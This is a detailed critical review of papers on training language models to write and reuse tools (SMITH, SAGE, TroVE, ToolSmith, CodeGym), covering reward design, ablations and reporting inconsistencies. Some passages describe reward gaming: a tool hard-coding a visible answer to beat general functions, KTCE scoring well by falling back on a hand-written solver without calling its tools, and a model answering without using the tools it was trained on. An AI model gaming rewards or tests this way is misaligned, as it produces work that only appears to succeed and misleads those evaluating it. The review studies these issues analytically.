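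- *Withhold the judge's score from tools that fail the check.* The arithmetic is sound even though it doesn't explain the collapse. If all eight tools in a group were broken, small differences in the judge's scores would become full-sized advantages. The same applies to any other bonus that a broken tool can earn.
- *Log each kind of failure separately.* This holds regardless of the cause. The total reward was still rising at step 5. Tam and colleagues suggest an alert when failures exceed 10%, which would have caught the problem at step 6, though it would also have gone off at steps 1 and 2.
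- *Enforce exact requirements with a rule, and watch for habits that spread too far.* This also holds regardless. A program can check whether a function exists more reliably than a judge can, and a style that helps at one step can cause failures at the next.

The finished system only partly follows these lessons. As the main text describes it, a mismatched schema no longer ends the attempt, and the judge's score is still halved instead of set to zero. Broken tools can therefore reach the judge and earn partial credit, which they could not do in the run that collapsed.

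## What makes a model write tools that are used again

SMITH's writer gets its reward for a tool once a caller has tried the 16 grading questions, and that reward stays the same however often models call the tool afterwards.

Whether a tool is reusable can mean at least three different things:

- *Call rate* is how often a caller chooses stored tools. Researchers report it as a share of all tool calls, or as the share of questions on which the caller uses at least one stored tool.
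- *Breadth* is the share of a set of questions that a particular caller answers correctly with one tool.
- *Portability* is how well the tool works for a model other than its writer.

A tool can do well on one measure and badly on another. A function that logs in to a music service may have a high call rate because most music tasks start with it, but it can't complete any of them alone. The ratio function from the merry-go-round example has more breadth than the specialised one, but it may be less portable to a weak caller.

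### Why one visible question isn't enough

If the reward depends on a question the model can see while writing the tool, a stored answer can earn more than a general function. For example, if a tenth of the model's general functions fail because of a bug, its general functions earn 0.9 on average, while a function that always returns the known answer earns 1. Testing the tool on even one hidden question reverses this, because the expected reward then equals the share of questions the tool answers correctly. Using more hidden questions, such as SMITH's 16, only makes the comparison less noisy.

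Grading tools on hidden questions encourages a model to write broader tools, but only across the kinds of question that the reward covers. SMITH grades a tool for greatest common divisors on questions about greatest common divisors. A function that could also find least common multiples would get no extra reward, and the added code might introduce a bug. The reward therefore encourages a specialised tool for each kind of task rather than shared components that help with several.

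### SMITH's tool pool

SMITH stores tools during training in a pool that supplies its use tasks. A tool needs only one correct answer in 16 to enter the pool. Once the pool holds 20 tools for a kind of task, each new tool replaces the lowest-scoring one, or the oldest of those tied for lowest. In a use task, Tam and colleagues give the caller one tool for that kind of task and two distractors from other kinds. If the pool has no tool for the task, the model has to build one first.

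The entry requirement is easy to meet. A tool that leads to the right answer only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of doing so on at least one of 16 questions. At a 10% success rate, that chance rises to 81%.

Tam and colleagues expect the deletions to raise the quality of the pool as training goes on. But under their rules the caller gets the most recently admitted tool, not the best one. If a new tool scores 1 out of 16, the caller gets it in every later use task until another tool enters, even if its predecessor scored 16 out of 16. The older tools appear only as distractors for other tasks, so deleting the worst of them improves the distractors but not the tool that the caller practises with.

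The distractors are usually easy to rule out, since few callers would choose a Tower of Hanoi solver for a question about common divisors. A tool for least common multiples is a closer match, but if the pool has a tool for every kind of task, that one is among the two distractors only a sixth of the time. The choice would be harder if every function were named `solve` and took only the parameter `question`, as one part of the paper requires, because the caller would then have only the descriptions to go by.

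When a caller answers a question with a stored tool, the reward goes only to the caller's attempt, not to the tool's writer. SMITH therefore rewards the model for breadth when it writes a tool and for skilful calling when it uses one, but it never rewards the writer for how often the tool is called.

The tests don't measure call rate either. For each kind of task, the model writes one tool from a few examples and applies it to every test question, without using the pool. An answer counts only if the caller invoked the tool. The resulting accuracy measures how broadly the tool works with that caller. The test guarantees reuse, so Tam and colleagues report no reuse rate. Other parts of the paper contradict this protocol. A table comparing SMITH with earlier systems describes the pool as "pre-built" at inference, and in an outline of the steps, the model builds a tool for each test problem.

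### Paying for reuse

SAGE, the system in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, rewards the model that wrote a skill when a later task succeeds with that skill. The experiments use AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with 750 tasks, grouped into 250 scenarios of three tasks with similar instructions. In one scenario, the agent has to text certain relatives or roommates who don't have an account with Venmo, a payment app.

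The agent writes a function, calls it, and stores it if it runs without error. It then starts a second task from the same scenario with those functions available. Hand-written tests check the final state of the apps, so no model judges the quality of the code. The rewards for the two tasks are

$$R^1 = r^1 + \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\,\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\,u \qquad R^2 = r^2 + \mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\,u$$

where *r*<sup>1</sup> and *r*<sup>2</sup> measure how fully the agent completed each task, from 0 to 1, and *u* is 1 if the second task used a skill from the first. A bracketed term is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

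| First task | Second task | Skill reused | *R*<sup>1</sup> | *R*<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Complete | Complete | No | 1 | 1 |
| Complete | Half complete | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half complete | Complete | Yes | 0.5 | 2 |

The bonus doesn't depend on how much the skill contributed, so a login function from the first task would qualify if the model called it in the second task and succeeded. The prompt asks for functions with several steps and no hard-coded values, which would rule out the most trivial skills, but the reward doesn't enforce this.

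SAGE trains Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, first on 1,129 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then with reinforcement learning. The table gives results on the standard test set of 168 tasks. Each scenario has three tasks and counts as solved only if the agent completes all of them.

| Version | Tasks solved | Scenarios solved | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
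| GRPO, no library, after Claude's examples | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| SAGE, tested with an empty library | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |
| SAGE, trained without the reuse bonus | 69.8% | 55.4% | 13.1 | 1,469 |
| SAGE, bonus for completing both tasks | 67.9% | 56.6% | 15.7 | 1,361 |
| SAGE, chains of three tasks | 70.6% | 54.8% | 14.3 | 2,585 |

The paper's headline 59% token saving for SAGE is relative to the first row. SAGE used slightly more tokens than GRPO did from the same starting point, so the saving comes mainly from Claude's examples, not from reuse.

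The evidence for the gain in solved scenarios is stronger. SAGE solved 9.5 points more scenarios than GRPO from the same starting point, and emptying its library removed 5.9 of those points. Yet the library raised the share of individual tasks solved by only 0.6 points. It seems to have made the three tasks in a scenario succeed or fail together more often, as one would expect if each skill tends to help or harm all three.

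Removing the reuse bonus lowered the share of solved scenarios by 5.3 points, or about three of the 56 scenarios. Each share is an average of three evaluations of one trained model, so a second training run might give a different gap. The bonus clearly changed the model's behaviour. With it, the model stored more skills and used them more often, but its success rate on tasks where it used a skill was similar with and without the bonus.

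A bonus for completing both tasks, whether or not the second reused a skill, led to less reuse than no bonus. The SAGE paper suggests that most successful pairs early in training didn't reuse a skill, so the bonus reinforced working without the library.

Chains of three tasks did worse than shorter chains, though they might be expected to encourage broader skills. The developers attribute this to an uneven distribution of rewards and noisier updates, since later tasks start with increasingly different libraries. The formula for longer chains also gives no extra credit for breadth, because a skill earns the same bonus of 1 whether one or two later tasks succeed with it. SMITH's average over 16 questions, by contrast, rises with every additional correct answer.

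A skill also has to be available when a task needs it. In the main tests, SAGE used AppWorld's scenario labels to offer only skills from the same scenario. The agent did almost as well when it searched for tasks with similar wording, solving 60.1% of scenarios. When it searched the skills themselves, it solved only 56.0% of scenarios and 66.3% of tasks, which was fewer tasks than it solved with an empty library.

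### Libraries that go unused

Without a reward for reuse, a model can build a library of tools and then barely use it. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) reran TroVE on MATH, a set of competition problems. Across 3,201 test questions, TroVE kept 15 functions it had written but reused only two in correct solutions, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

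TroVE's accuracy therefore had to come from something other than reusing tools. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues kept TroVE's 15 responses per question but stopped the model from importing functions. Accuracy rose on three of the four subjects they tested, significantly on two. On number theory, for example, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. Geometry did slightly better with the toolbox, but the toolbox for that subject contained only import statements for existing Python packages.

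*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) similarly found that TroVE's apparent advantage came mostly from repeated sampling. The original study reported 22% accuracy for TroVE and 12% for a model that wrote programs without a toolbox. When that model got 15 attempts per question, as TroVE had, its accuracy rose to 24%.

LEGO-Prover showed the same pattern in formal mathematics. It writes proofs that the program Isabelle checks, and it stores lemmas, or intermediate results, for later use. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that it had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 appeared in the prompts that led to its successful proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. Counting any lemma whose name appeared again raised the total to six, and none was reused more than once.

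A lemma could still help as an example without appearing in the proof. To test this, they gave each problem its own library, so nothing could pass between problems. This version solved only one problem fewer than the original, but the test covered just 12 problems and two trials. In a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) study LEGO-Prover more closely and call for evaluations that examine how a system behaves and give its baselines an equal computing budget.

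Accuracy is a poor substitute for such evidence because a capable model can score well while ignoring a useless library, and a weak model can fail even with an excellent one. For example, Tam and colleagues found that KTCE reached 100% accuracy on bit counting, the Tower of Hanoi and some other tasks without ever invoking its generated tools, because its code fell back on a hand-written solver.

These systems all prompt a model without training it, so their failures don't show that training with a reward would fail too. The questions may also have been unsuitable, and even a reward can't produce much reuse if the questions have little in common. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that MATH problems are too varied to share many functions beyond those already in Python's libraries. In SMITH's tasks, by contrast, one algorithm handles every question of a given kind.

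### When the agent can choose

*TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents choose between old and new tools. The agents answer questions about images by searching the web, and they start with eight basic tools, such as image search and text recognition.

ToolSmith collects the agent's failures and has a language model pick out those that need a new tool. GPT-5 then writes the tool, which must run once on a minimal made-up input, pass a language model's review on four scales, and differ enough from the existing tools. The reviewer is a quality judge, but it only filters tools. ToolSmith uses no reinforcement learning, and GPT-5 receives no reward for the tools it writes.

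For each question, a search step offers the agent a few of the generated tools alongside the eight basic ones. Sun and colleagues report these call rates:

| Questions | Share of calls to generated tools | Share of questions using one |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 27% | 40.9% |
| Out-of-domain | 15% | 16.3% |

In-domain questions come from the datasets where failures prompted the tools, but from separate test sets. Out-of-domain questions come from ten other benchmarks. The share of questions on which the agent used a generated tool was less than half as large out of domain as in domain, but the share of calls that went to generated tools fell less steeply. Either the agent relied heavily on generated tools when it used them, or the questions where it used them took unusually many calls.

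Sun and colleagues argue that higher adoption goes with larger gains in accuracy. Their default agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, fits this pattern. It gained 2.20 points in-domain and 1.33 out-of-domain. But a 32-billion-parameter version gained more out-of-domain than in-domain (2.98 points against 1.67), as did GPT-5 (2.40 against 1.04). They don't report separate call rates for those models, so the link remains uncertain.

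A high call rate can also be harmful. Some of the generated tools returned false information, and the agent sometimes relied on it instead of a correct result it already had from a basic tool.

### Tools for other models

Portability is the easiest of the three measures to test, because it only requires giving the same tools to a different caller. Tam and colleagues did this with LFM2.5, the 350-million-parameter model. The table gives its accuracy with tools from different writers.

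| Writer | 13 training tasks | Ten unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 36.8% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 10.4% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with SMITH | 38.9% | 42.9% |

On unfamiliar tasks, training the 4-billion-parameter tool writer raised the accuracy of LFM2.5, the small caller, from 23.4% to 42.9%, slightly above what it achieved with tools from a much larger writer. SMITH's reward never involved LFM2.5, so the improvement wasn't specific to the caller that graded the tools.

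LFM2.5's accuracy on the training tasks after training is 38.9% in the paper's table but 21.1% in its text. Training raised accuracy by 2.1 points if the table is correct and lowered it by 15.7 points if the text is correct, so it is unclear whether training helped on these tasks.

Tam and colleagues also tested SMITH's tools with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 caller, comparing them with tools that the caller wrote for itself rather than with having no tools.

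| Tasks | Own tools | SMITH's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unfamiliar reasoning tasks | 71.9% | 74.5% |
| 13 training tasks | 78.1% | 84.6% |
| TabMWP-Hard (large tables) | 0.7% | 38.8% |
| GQA (photographs) | 20.2% | 30.2% |
| All 25 tasks | 70.2% | 76.6% |

A small model trained to write tools can therefore supply useful ones to a much larger model that calls them. But the overall gain of 6.4 points is less general than it looks, because about half of it comes from tasks that SMITH trained on, and almost a quarter comes from TabMWP-Hard alone, where the large model's own tool barely worked.

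The gain on the ten unfamiliar reasoning tasks is also uncertain. The 2.6-point gain is measured against a score of 71.9% for the large model with its own tools, but the paper's main results give 74.1%, which would reduce the gain to 0.4 points. On the training tasks, the main results give the large model 74.0% instead of 78.1%, which would make the gain there larger.

Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that a tool's portability depends heavily on which model wrote it. They gave tools written by three models to three calling models and tested each pair on two benchmarks. Every caller did best with GPT-5's tools and worst with Qwen3-VL-8B's, which left each caller less accurate than the eight basic tools alone did. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.0% with the basic tools, 52.0% after adding its own tools and 58.0% after adding GPT-5's.

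## Unfamiliar tasks, with and without a quality judge

On ten reasoning tasks absent from its training, SMITH answered 47.0% of questions correctly before training, 67.8% after training without a quality judge, and 78.3% after training with one. Tam and colleagues obtained these figures in an ablation, which compared the full system with versions that lack or change some part of it. How strongly the 10.5-point gap supports an effect of the judge depends partly on how many tools each score is based on.

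### What the tests measure

Tam and colleagues use four sets of questions:

| Test | Content | Tools behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 13 kinds of reasoning problem | One per task |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Ten other kinds from the same collection | One per task |
| TabMWP-Hard | Questions about large tables | One |
| GQA | Questions about photographs | The best of ten |

Some of the unfamiliar tasks closely resemble trained ones. The goal in Puzzle-24 is to make 24 from given numbers, and Countdown, a training task, is the same puzzle with other targets. Learning to solve polynomial equations also prepares a writer well for the task called simple equations. Syllogisms and group anagrams are less like anything in training.

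The paper's main text describes the test on trained tasks as using only questions from the hardest level, but an appendix describes 70 questions from each level. The appendix is probably right, because the question counts in the KTCE breakdown are multiples of 70 for all 13 tasks. If so, the test is lenient toward narrow tools, since a tool that works only at the easiest of three levels still scores about a third.

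For the unfamiliar tasks, the scores in the main results are consistent with an average over five task groups rather than ten individual tasks. Group anagrams is the only task in its group, so it counts for a fifth of the average, while each of the three arithmetic tasks counts for a fifteenth. If the one tool for group anagrams failed, SMITH's average would fall by almost 19 points. Even if all ten tasks had equal weight, one tool going from perfect to useless would lower the average by 10 points, about as much as removing the judge does.

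The weighting probably explains why the 30-billion-parameter caller, using its own tools, scores 74.1% on these tasks in one table and 71.9% in another. Weighting the tasks equally changes 74.1% to 71.9% if Puzzle-24 is the only task in the games group. In that case, the reported 2.6-point gain from SMITH's tools is correct.

### One tool for a thousand tables

TabMWP-Hard starts from word problems about small tables, which Qwen3-4B can answer in prose with 96.8% accuracy. One problem asks how much more money Eve donated to clean water than Eli did, and the original table lists five people. Tam and colleagues kept the answer at $10 but added about 300 rows and four irrelevant columns, and they placed similar names, such as Ev and Elliot, beside the relevant rows.

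The writer sees four questions with their original small tables and writes one tool. If the tool fails to parse or run, the writer gets no second attempt, and every test question scores zero. The format can also change between the small tables and the large ones. The original price lists have no header, but the enlarged ones do, so a tool that expects a price on every line may fail on the header. It is also unclear how the table reaches the tool. If the caller has to copy hundreds of rows into the call, the score also depends on how accurately it copies them.

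When each tool writer is judged on a single tool, luck can look like a difference in skill. If two equally good writers each have an even chance of producing a tool that scores 40% or one that scores 18%, comparing one tool from each will show a 22-point gap half the time. Testing on thousands of questions doesn't fix this, because each writer's one tool answers them all.

The published scores look erratic. The untrained 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.7% with its own tool, while the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 19.7%. This gap is more likely to come from one bad tool than from a real difference in ability.

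### The best of ten tools for photographs

SMITH's model can't see images, so for GQA it gets three ready-made functions. One locates a named object in a photograph, one answers a question about it, and one crops the photograph. The writer combines these into a tool after seeing ten questions with answers but no images. A single line that passes the question straight to the question-answering function would be a valid tool.

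Here the writer produces ten tools, and only the one that does best on 100 separate questions is tested. Selecting the best tool tends to hide differences between writers. A writer that produces a good tool one time in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one in ten attempts, compared with 99.9% for a writer that succeeds half the time. Selection also uses known answers to remove bad tools, so it may filter out the same faults that a judge would have discouraged during training.

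The paper is also inconsistent about this procedure. One appendix describes a single build with no retry for every benchmark, including GQA. But the main text describes SMITH's general procedure as writing several versions of a tool and picking the best, which would mean the reasoning tests used selection too.

### The ablation

All versions start from the same 4-billion-parameter model. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

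| Version | Caller | Tool use | Trained tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | TabMWP-Hard | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 61.85 | 47.01 | 19.70 | 20.86 |
| Create only | 30B | No | 77.43 | 59.39 | 15.60 | 37.01 |
| Create only | 4B | No | 73.88 | 68.80 | 17.70 | 35.82 |
| Decoupled creation and use | 30B | Yes | 76.44 | 58.93 | 13.90 | 35.04 |
| No copying into the caller ("no sync") | 4B | Yes | 80.29 | 66.89 | 25.81 | 24.58 |
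| No quality judge | Itself | Yes | 82.57 | 67.81 | 18.30 | 42.63 |
| One grading question (*K* = 1) | Itself | Yes | 78.64 | 73.93 | 46.77 | 32.30 |
| Full SMITH | Itself | Yes | 86.61 | 78.33 | 40.40 | 42.62 |

The judge's apparent contribution varies widely by task. Adding it raises accuracy by 4.0 points on trained tasks, 10.5 on unfamiliar ones and 22.1 on TabMWP-Hard. On GQA, accuracy with and without the judge differs by 0.01 points, which is less than one question in the test set of 2,516.

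Training without the judge still produces 84% of SMITH's gain over the untrained model on trained tasks, 66% on unfamiliar tasks and all of it on GQA. It produces none of the gain on TabMWP-Hard, where the score is slightly below the untrained model's.

The difference is therefore largest in the test that relies on a single tool and absent in the test that selects from ten. We would expect this pattern if the judge mainly made bad tools rarer, but also if it made little difference to table questions and one version happened to write a better tool. The unfamiliar reasoning tasks are better evidence because they involve ten tools, though that is still a small sample.

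Removing the judge isn't unusually damaging compared with other changes. When Tam and colleagues kept the judge but stopped copying the model's new weights into the caller, accuracy fell by 11.4 points on unfamiliar tasks and 18.0 points on GQA.

The strangest result comes from the version with one grading question. It scores 6.4 points higher than full SMITH on TabMWP-Hard, although its answer reward is much noisier. It also scores 6.1 points higher on unfamiliar tasks than the version with 16 questions and no judge. The noisier answer reward may have given more influence to the judge, whose feedback on code applies to many kinds of task. Or the lead on TabMWP-Hard may come from a lucky tool, in which case it roughly shows how much those scores vary.

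### Does training without a judge hurt transfer?

Tam and colleagues conclude that coupling tool creation with tool use raises accuracy on trained tasks but "hurts held-out transfer" unless the judge's score is also present. The table below shows how the version without a judge differs from three others, in percentage points.

| Compared with | Trained tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | TabMWP-Hard | GQA |
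|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | +20.7 | +20.8 | −1.4 | +21.8 |
| Create only, 4B caller | +8.7 | −1.0 | +0.6 | +6.8 |
| Create only, 30B caller | +5.1 | +8.4 | +2.7 | +5.6 |

"Hurts" is too strong a word for these results. The only loss on unfamiliar reasoning tasks is one point, against the create-only version with a 4-billion-parameter caller. The same comparison shows a gain of almost 7 points on GQA, which is further from the training tasks. Against the other create-only version, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks is 8.4 points higher.

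Before training, the model was 14.8 points less accurate on unfamiliar tasks than on the tasks used in training. Training without a judge left this gap unchanged, while training with the judge narrowed it to 8.3 points. These results fit the view that the judge improves transfer, but not the view that training without it makes transfer worse.

It is unclear what the create-only versions were rewarded for. Tam and colleagues write that their reward depends only on "the quality of the generated code". If that means the judge's score, the 4B create-only version learned from a judge and not from answers, while the no-judge version did the reverse. Each reached about 68% on unfamiliar tasks, while full SMITH reached 78%, which would suggest that models learn different things from the two rewards. But if the create-only reward came from a caller's answers, comparing the create-only version with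 full SMITH mostly shows what practice at calling tools adds.

The decoupled version raises a similar problem. It pairs the writer from the create-only version that used the 30B caller with a separately trained 4B caller. Tam and colleagues compare its 58.9% on unfamiliar tasks with the 68.8% of the other create-only version, and conclude that training one model for both jobs drives SMITH's gains. The natural comparison is with the version that supplied its writer, which scored 59.4%, so the specialist caller made almost no difference to the score with that writer's tools. This result is little evidence on whether joint training is better, because full SMITH differs from the decoupled version in several other ways.

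The caller may also have changed between rows at test time. The ablation's caption defines the caller as the model that invokes the tool "at eval", which could mean grading during training, the final test or both. This doesn't affect the comparison between the versions with and without the judge, because the ablation lists the trained model as its own caller in both.

None of the eight versions rewards the model only for producing code that runs, so the ablation can't show what that reward would achieve. It can show what an answer reward achieves without a judge, apparently with the format reward still in place.

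### How much could be chance

The ablation gives one score per version, with no measure of spread. In their main results, Tam and colleagues report a spread of 2.2 points around SMITH's 79.9% on unfamiliar tasks. If the score without the judge varied as little, variation between evaluations would rarely produce a gap of 10.5 points.

A model trained to imitate GPT-4.1's tools is less consistent, with a spread of 4.1 points overall and 15.2 on the logic tasks. SMITH's overall spread of 2.2 points is hard to reconcile with the spreads of its five groups, which range from 0.4 to 2.6, because an average of those groups can't have a spread above about 1.4.

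All these spreads come from evaluating one trained model several times. They don't include differences between training runs, which could be larger because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever tools the model happens to sample early. Training both versions three times would take 9 to 18 days on the single workstation GPU that Tam and colleagues used. As of early October 2026, about two months after the paper appeared, nobody seems to have published a replication.

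Some scores also change from one table to another:

| Test | Untrained, ablation | Untrained, main results | SMITH, ablation | SMITH, main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 61.85 | 77.6 | 86.61 | 85.2 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 47.01 | 58.3 | 78.33 | 79.9 |
| TabMWP-Hard | 19.70 | 19.7 | 40.40 | 40.4 |
| GQA | 20.86 | 35.0 | 42.62 | 42.6 |

SMITH's scores are nearly the same in the main results and the ablation, but the untrained model's scores differ by 11 to 16 points on three tests. Tam and colleagues rewrote LATM's prompt for the main results to make schemas clearer, and the ablation may use the older prompt. However, it would be odd for that change not to affect the score on TabMWP-Hard.

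The apparent benefit of training without a judge depends heavily on the baseline. Measured against the higher baseline, the gain is only 5.0 points on trained tasks, 9.5 on unfamiliar ones and 7.6 on GQA. The gain is still larger on unfamiliar tasks than on trained ones, so using the higher baseline does not strengthen the claim that transfer suffers. It makes the judge look more important, however, because adding the judge roughly doubles the gain on unfamiliar tasks when measured this way.

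### What the judge looks for

The judge scores each tool from 0 to 5 on code correctness, clarity, schema quality, agreement between schema and code, and overall quality. The reward uses the overall score, which may be at most one point higher than the correctness score, so a tool that doesn't work can't get a high overall score for good names and a tidy schema.

Much of the rubric is about whether the tool covers the whole task. The judge compares the code with the kind of task and a sample question, and a tool that handles only some cases should score poorly however neat it looks. The sample questions in the rubric's worked examples are hard, such as an equation of degree 5. If the judge is also given hard questions during training, it has information that the model writing the tool doesn't, and it could mark down a tool that handles two numbers because the sample question has four. The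 answer reward already penalises that tool, but unlike the judge's score, it depends on which questions happen to be drawn.

The rubric also penalises fragile parsing, especially hand-written text patterns used where a suitable library exists. An answer reward may not penalise this fault, because programs generate SMITH's training questions and the wording varies little, so a tool that relies on one exact phrase can answer all 16 correctly. The fault appears when the input changes, for example when a price list gains a header. This would explain why the judge matters most on TabMWP-Hard and not at all on GQA, where the tool can pass the question to another model without parsing it. But Tam and colleagues don't publish the tools from the two versions, so readers can't check whether the parsing differs.

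The judge must separately assess whether a model that sees only the schema could construct a correct call. SMITH's answer reward tests the same thing with a single caller, which is usually a recent copy of the writer and may interpret an ambiguous parameter the same way the writer did. A judge might still notice the ambiguity.

The judge may have helped partly by making more groups informative, since its score can differ from tool to tool even when all eight earn the same answer reward. Separating this effect from the value of its quality judgments would require replacing the judge with a simpler score that also varies within groups, such as the number of library functions a tool uses.

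### A rubric at odds with the interface

SMITH's instructions specify a function named `solve` with a single parameter, `question`, but the judge's rubric penalises this interface. The rubric gives a clarity score of 2 to a generic name, listing `solve` as an example, and a score of 1 to a function that takes all its input as one opaque string.

Clarity doesn't enter the reward directly, but the interface can also lower the overall score. In the rubric's example, an equation solver that takes a single string gets only 2 out of 5 overall, although its method works for any degree. The bit-counting function gets 4.

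If the training program divides these scores by five, the difference is 0.4 before weighting. Tam and colleagues state that the format reward enforces the prescribed interface, so a writer that ignores the interface loses 0.5. The judge would then encourage the writer to design tools that the format check rejects. If every tool in a group follows the rule, the judge's penalty cancels out, and the judge affects training only through other differences between the tools, such as the robustness of their code.

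The effect on unfamiliar tasks is hard to predict. A tool that takes the whole question has to parse it, which makes the rubric's warnings about parsing more useful. But much of the rubric's advice about parameters and types is useless when the tool can have only one parameter. It is unclear which interface the final runs used, which makes the ablation harder to interpret.

### Which model was the judge?

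The SMITH paper's introduction describes a judge that is periodically updated with copies of the model in training, and an appendix also attributes this design to the final system. But the section on 8-billion-parameter models contrasts self-judging with "an external 30B-A3B model", and the discussion of limitations also refers to a 30-billion-parameter judge.

If the judge was the larger model, its advantage might come from knowledge that the 4-billion-parameter writer lacks. In the main results, the larger model's tools for unfamiliar tasks score 74.1% before any training, compared with 58.3% for the smaller model's. The writer could learn some of that ability from the larger model's judgments, much as it would through imitation. The claim in Tam and colleagues' conclusion that SMITH needs no larger frozen teacher would then be misleading.

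If the judge was instead a copy of the writer, the improvement came from the model's ability to recognise faults in its own code. That would be more surprising, and the method would be cheaper to use.

### Judging its own tools

An experiment compared two judges of the tools Qwen3-8B built, a 30-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-8B itself. Both judges had the same instructions.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Trained tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | TabMWP-Hard | GQA |
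|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.6 | 72.2 | 42.4 | 17.3 |
| SMITH, larger judge | 79.4 | 81.7 | 56.7 | 28.7 |
| SMITH, judging itself | 74.7 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 16.3 |

Self-judging raised accuracy on unfamiliar reasoning tasks by 4.2 points over the larger judge, but it lowered the GQA score by 12.4 points, to below that of the untrained model. Tam and colleagues suggest that the smaller judge is weaker but less biased toward the training tasks. This could explain the higher reasoning scores but not the drop on GQA, which is even less like the training tasks.

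These results are also hard to reconcile with the ablation on the smaller model, where removing the judge lowered scores on unfamiliar tasks by 10.5 points but did not lower the GQA score. In these results, weakening the judge raised scores on unfamiliar tasks and lowered them on GQA. If a better judge reliably improved transfer, both changes should have lowered scores on unfamiliar tasks. GQA scores don't rise with model size either, since the trained 4-billion-parameter model reached 42.6% and the trained 8-billion-parameter model only 28.7%.

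The experiment includes no 8-billion-parameter version without a judge, so it can't show whether self-judging is better than no judge. That comparison would be more useful for someone who wants to avoid a second model.

### Rewards and imitation

A model can also learn to write tools by copying a stronger model. Tam and colleagues trained two models this way from the same 4-billion-parameter base. One learned from GPT-4.1's tools and successful examples of calling them, and the other from ReTool's published solutions, which use throwaway programs.

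| Model | Trained tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | TabMWP-Hard | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool, imitation only | 92.2 | 63.2 | 3.0 | 26.1 |
| Imitating GPT-4.1's tools | 81.7 | 65.8 | 7.1 | 56.0 |
| SMITH | 85.2 | 79.9 | 40.4 | 42.6 |

ReTool does best on SMITH's 13 training tasks and scores 29 points lower on the ten unfamiliar ones. Tam and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. But their appendix on ReTool describes only its official training set. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) reports that this set contains 2,000 solutions to mathematics problems. If the model learned only from that set, SMITH's training tasks were new to it too, so it can't have overfitted to them. The ten unfamiliar tasks may just be harder to solve this way. The untrained model also does worse on them, scoring 19 points lower with LATM.

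The baseline also omits the reinforcement learning that Feng and colleagues used after imitation, so it says nothing about ReTool's reward.

The model trained to imitate GPT-4.1 beats SMITH by 13 points on GQA. Tam and colleagues say this is because GPT-4.1 understands images and passes on ways of handling them. But by their description, the training examples cover only the 13 reasoning tasks, none of which involves an image. A simpler possibility is that the imitating model wrote a plain tool that sends most questions to the question-answering function, while SMITH's tool-writing model produced a more elaborate one that failed more often.

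On unfamiliar reasoning tasks, SMITH leads the two imitators by at least 14 points. Tam and colleagues credit this lead to learning from a verifiable reward, but most of it depends on the judge. Without the judge, SMITH scored 67.8% in the ablation, 2 points above the model trained to imitate GPT-4.1, whose scores have a spread of 4.1. An answer reward alone therefore did about as well as imitation on these tasks, and it didn't need a stronger model to copy.

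### Transfer in calling tools

Evidence that answer rewards transfer to unfamiliar tasks is stronger for calling tools than for writing them. With SMITH, accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where the functions are already defined, rose from 45.1% to 48.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 43.3% to 55.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 36.3% to 38.7% for Granite-3.3-8B. The judge probably contributed little directly to these gains, because it scores the tools that the model builds, not its calls. But Tam and colleagues report no leaderboard score for the version without a judge.

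Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test without a quality judge in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*. They turned programming problems into more than 13,000 small environments, each with its own tools. In one, the agent has to find the number closest to 8 in a sorted list that it can't see. It can call one function to get the list's length and another to look up the number at a given position. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

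Du and colleagues then tested the trained models on six benchmarks unlike these environments, including customer service, household tasks in a text-based world, and logic puzzles. They also trained two models by imitation, each on 10,000 examples. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Training | New CodeGym environments | Six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 42.3 |
| Imitating reference solutions | 65.6 | 41.3 |
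| Imitating a stronger model | 75.0 | 47.9 |
| Answer reward | 81.0 | 49.6 |

Training with the answer reward gave the best average on unfamiliar benchmarks, but it beat imitating a stronger model by only 1.7 points. The model trained by imitation scored higher on airline customer service, at 44.8% against 31.2%, while the model trained on rewards led on four of the other five benchmarks. Du and colleagues ran the reward training once at this size, so the 1.7-point difference could be chance. The 7.3-point gain over the untrained model is more convincing, because the other models they trained also improved on average, by 2.4 to 4.6 points.

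The choice of training tasks mattered too. Training on environments that Du and colleagues had not filtered for difficulty and variety of tool calls gave an average of 46.2% on the six benchmarks. A strong reasoning model, QwQ-32B, tended to work out answers without calling the tools. Harder inputs were meant to discourage this, but the model still made far fewer calls than the reference solutions. SMITH's tool-call rule tries to prevent the same shortcut in build tasks.

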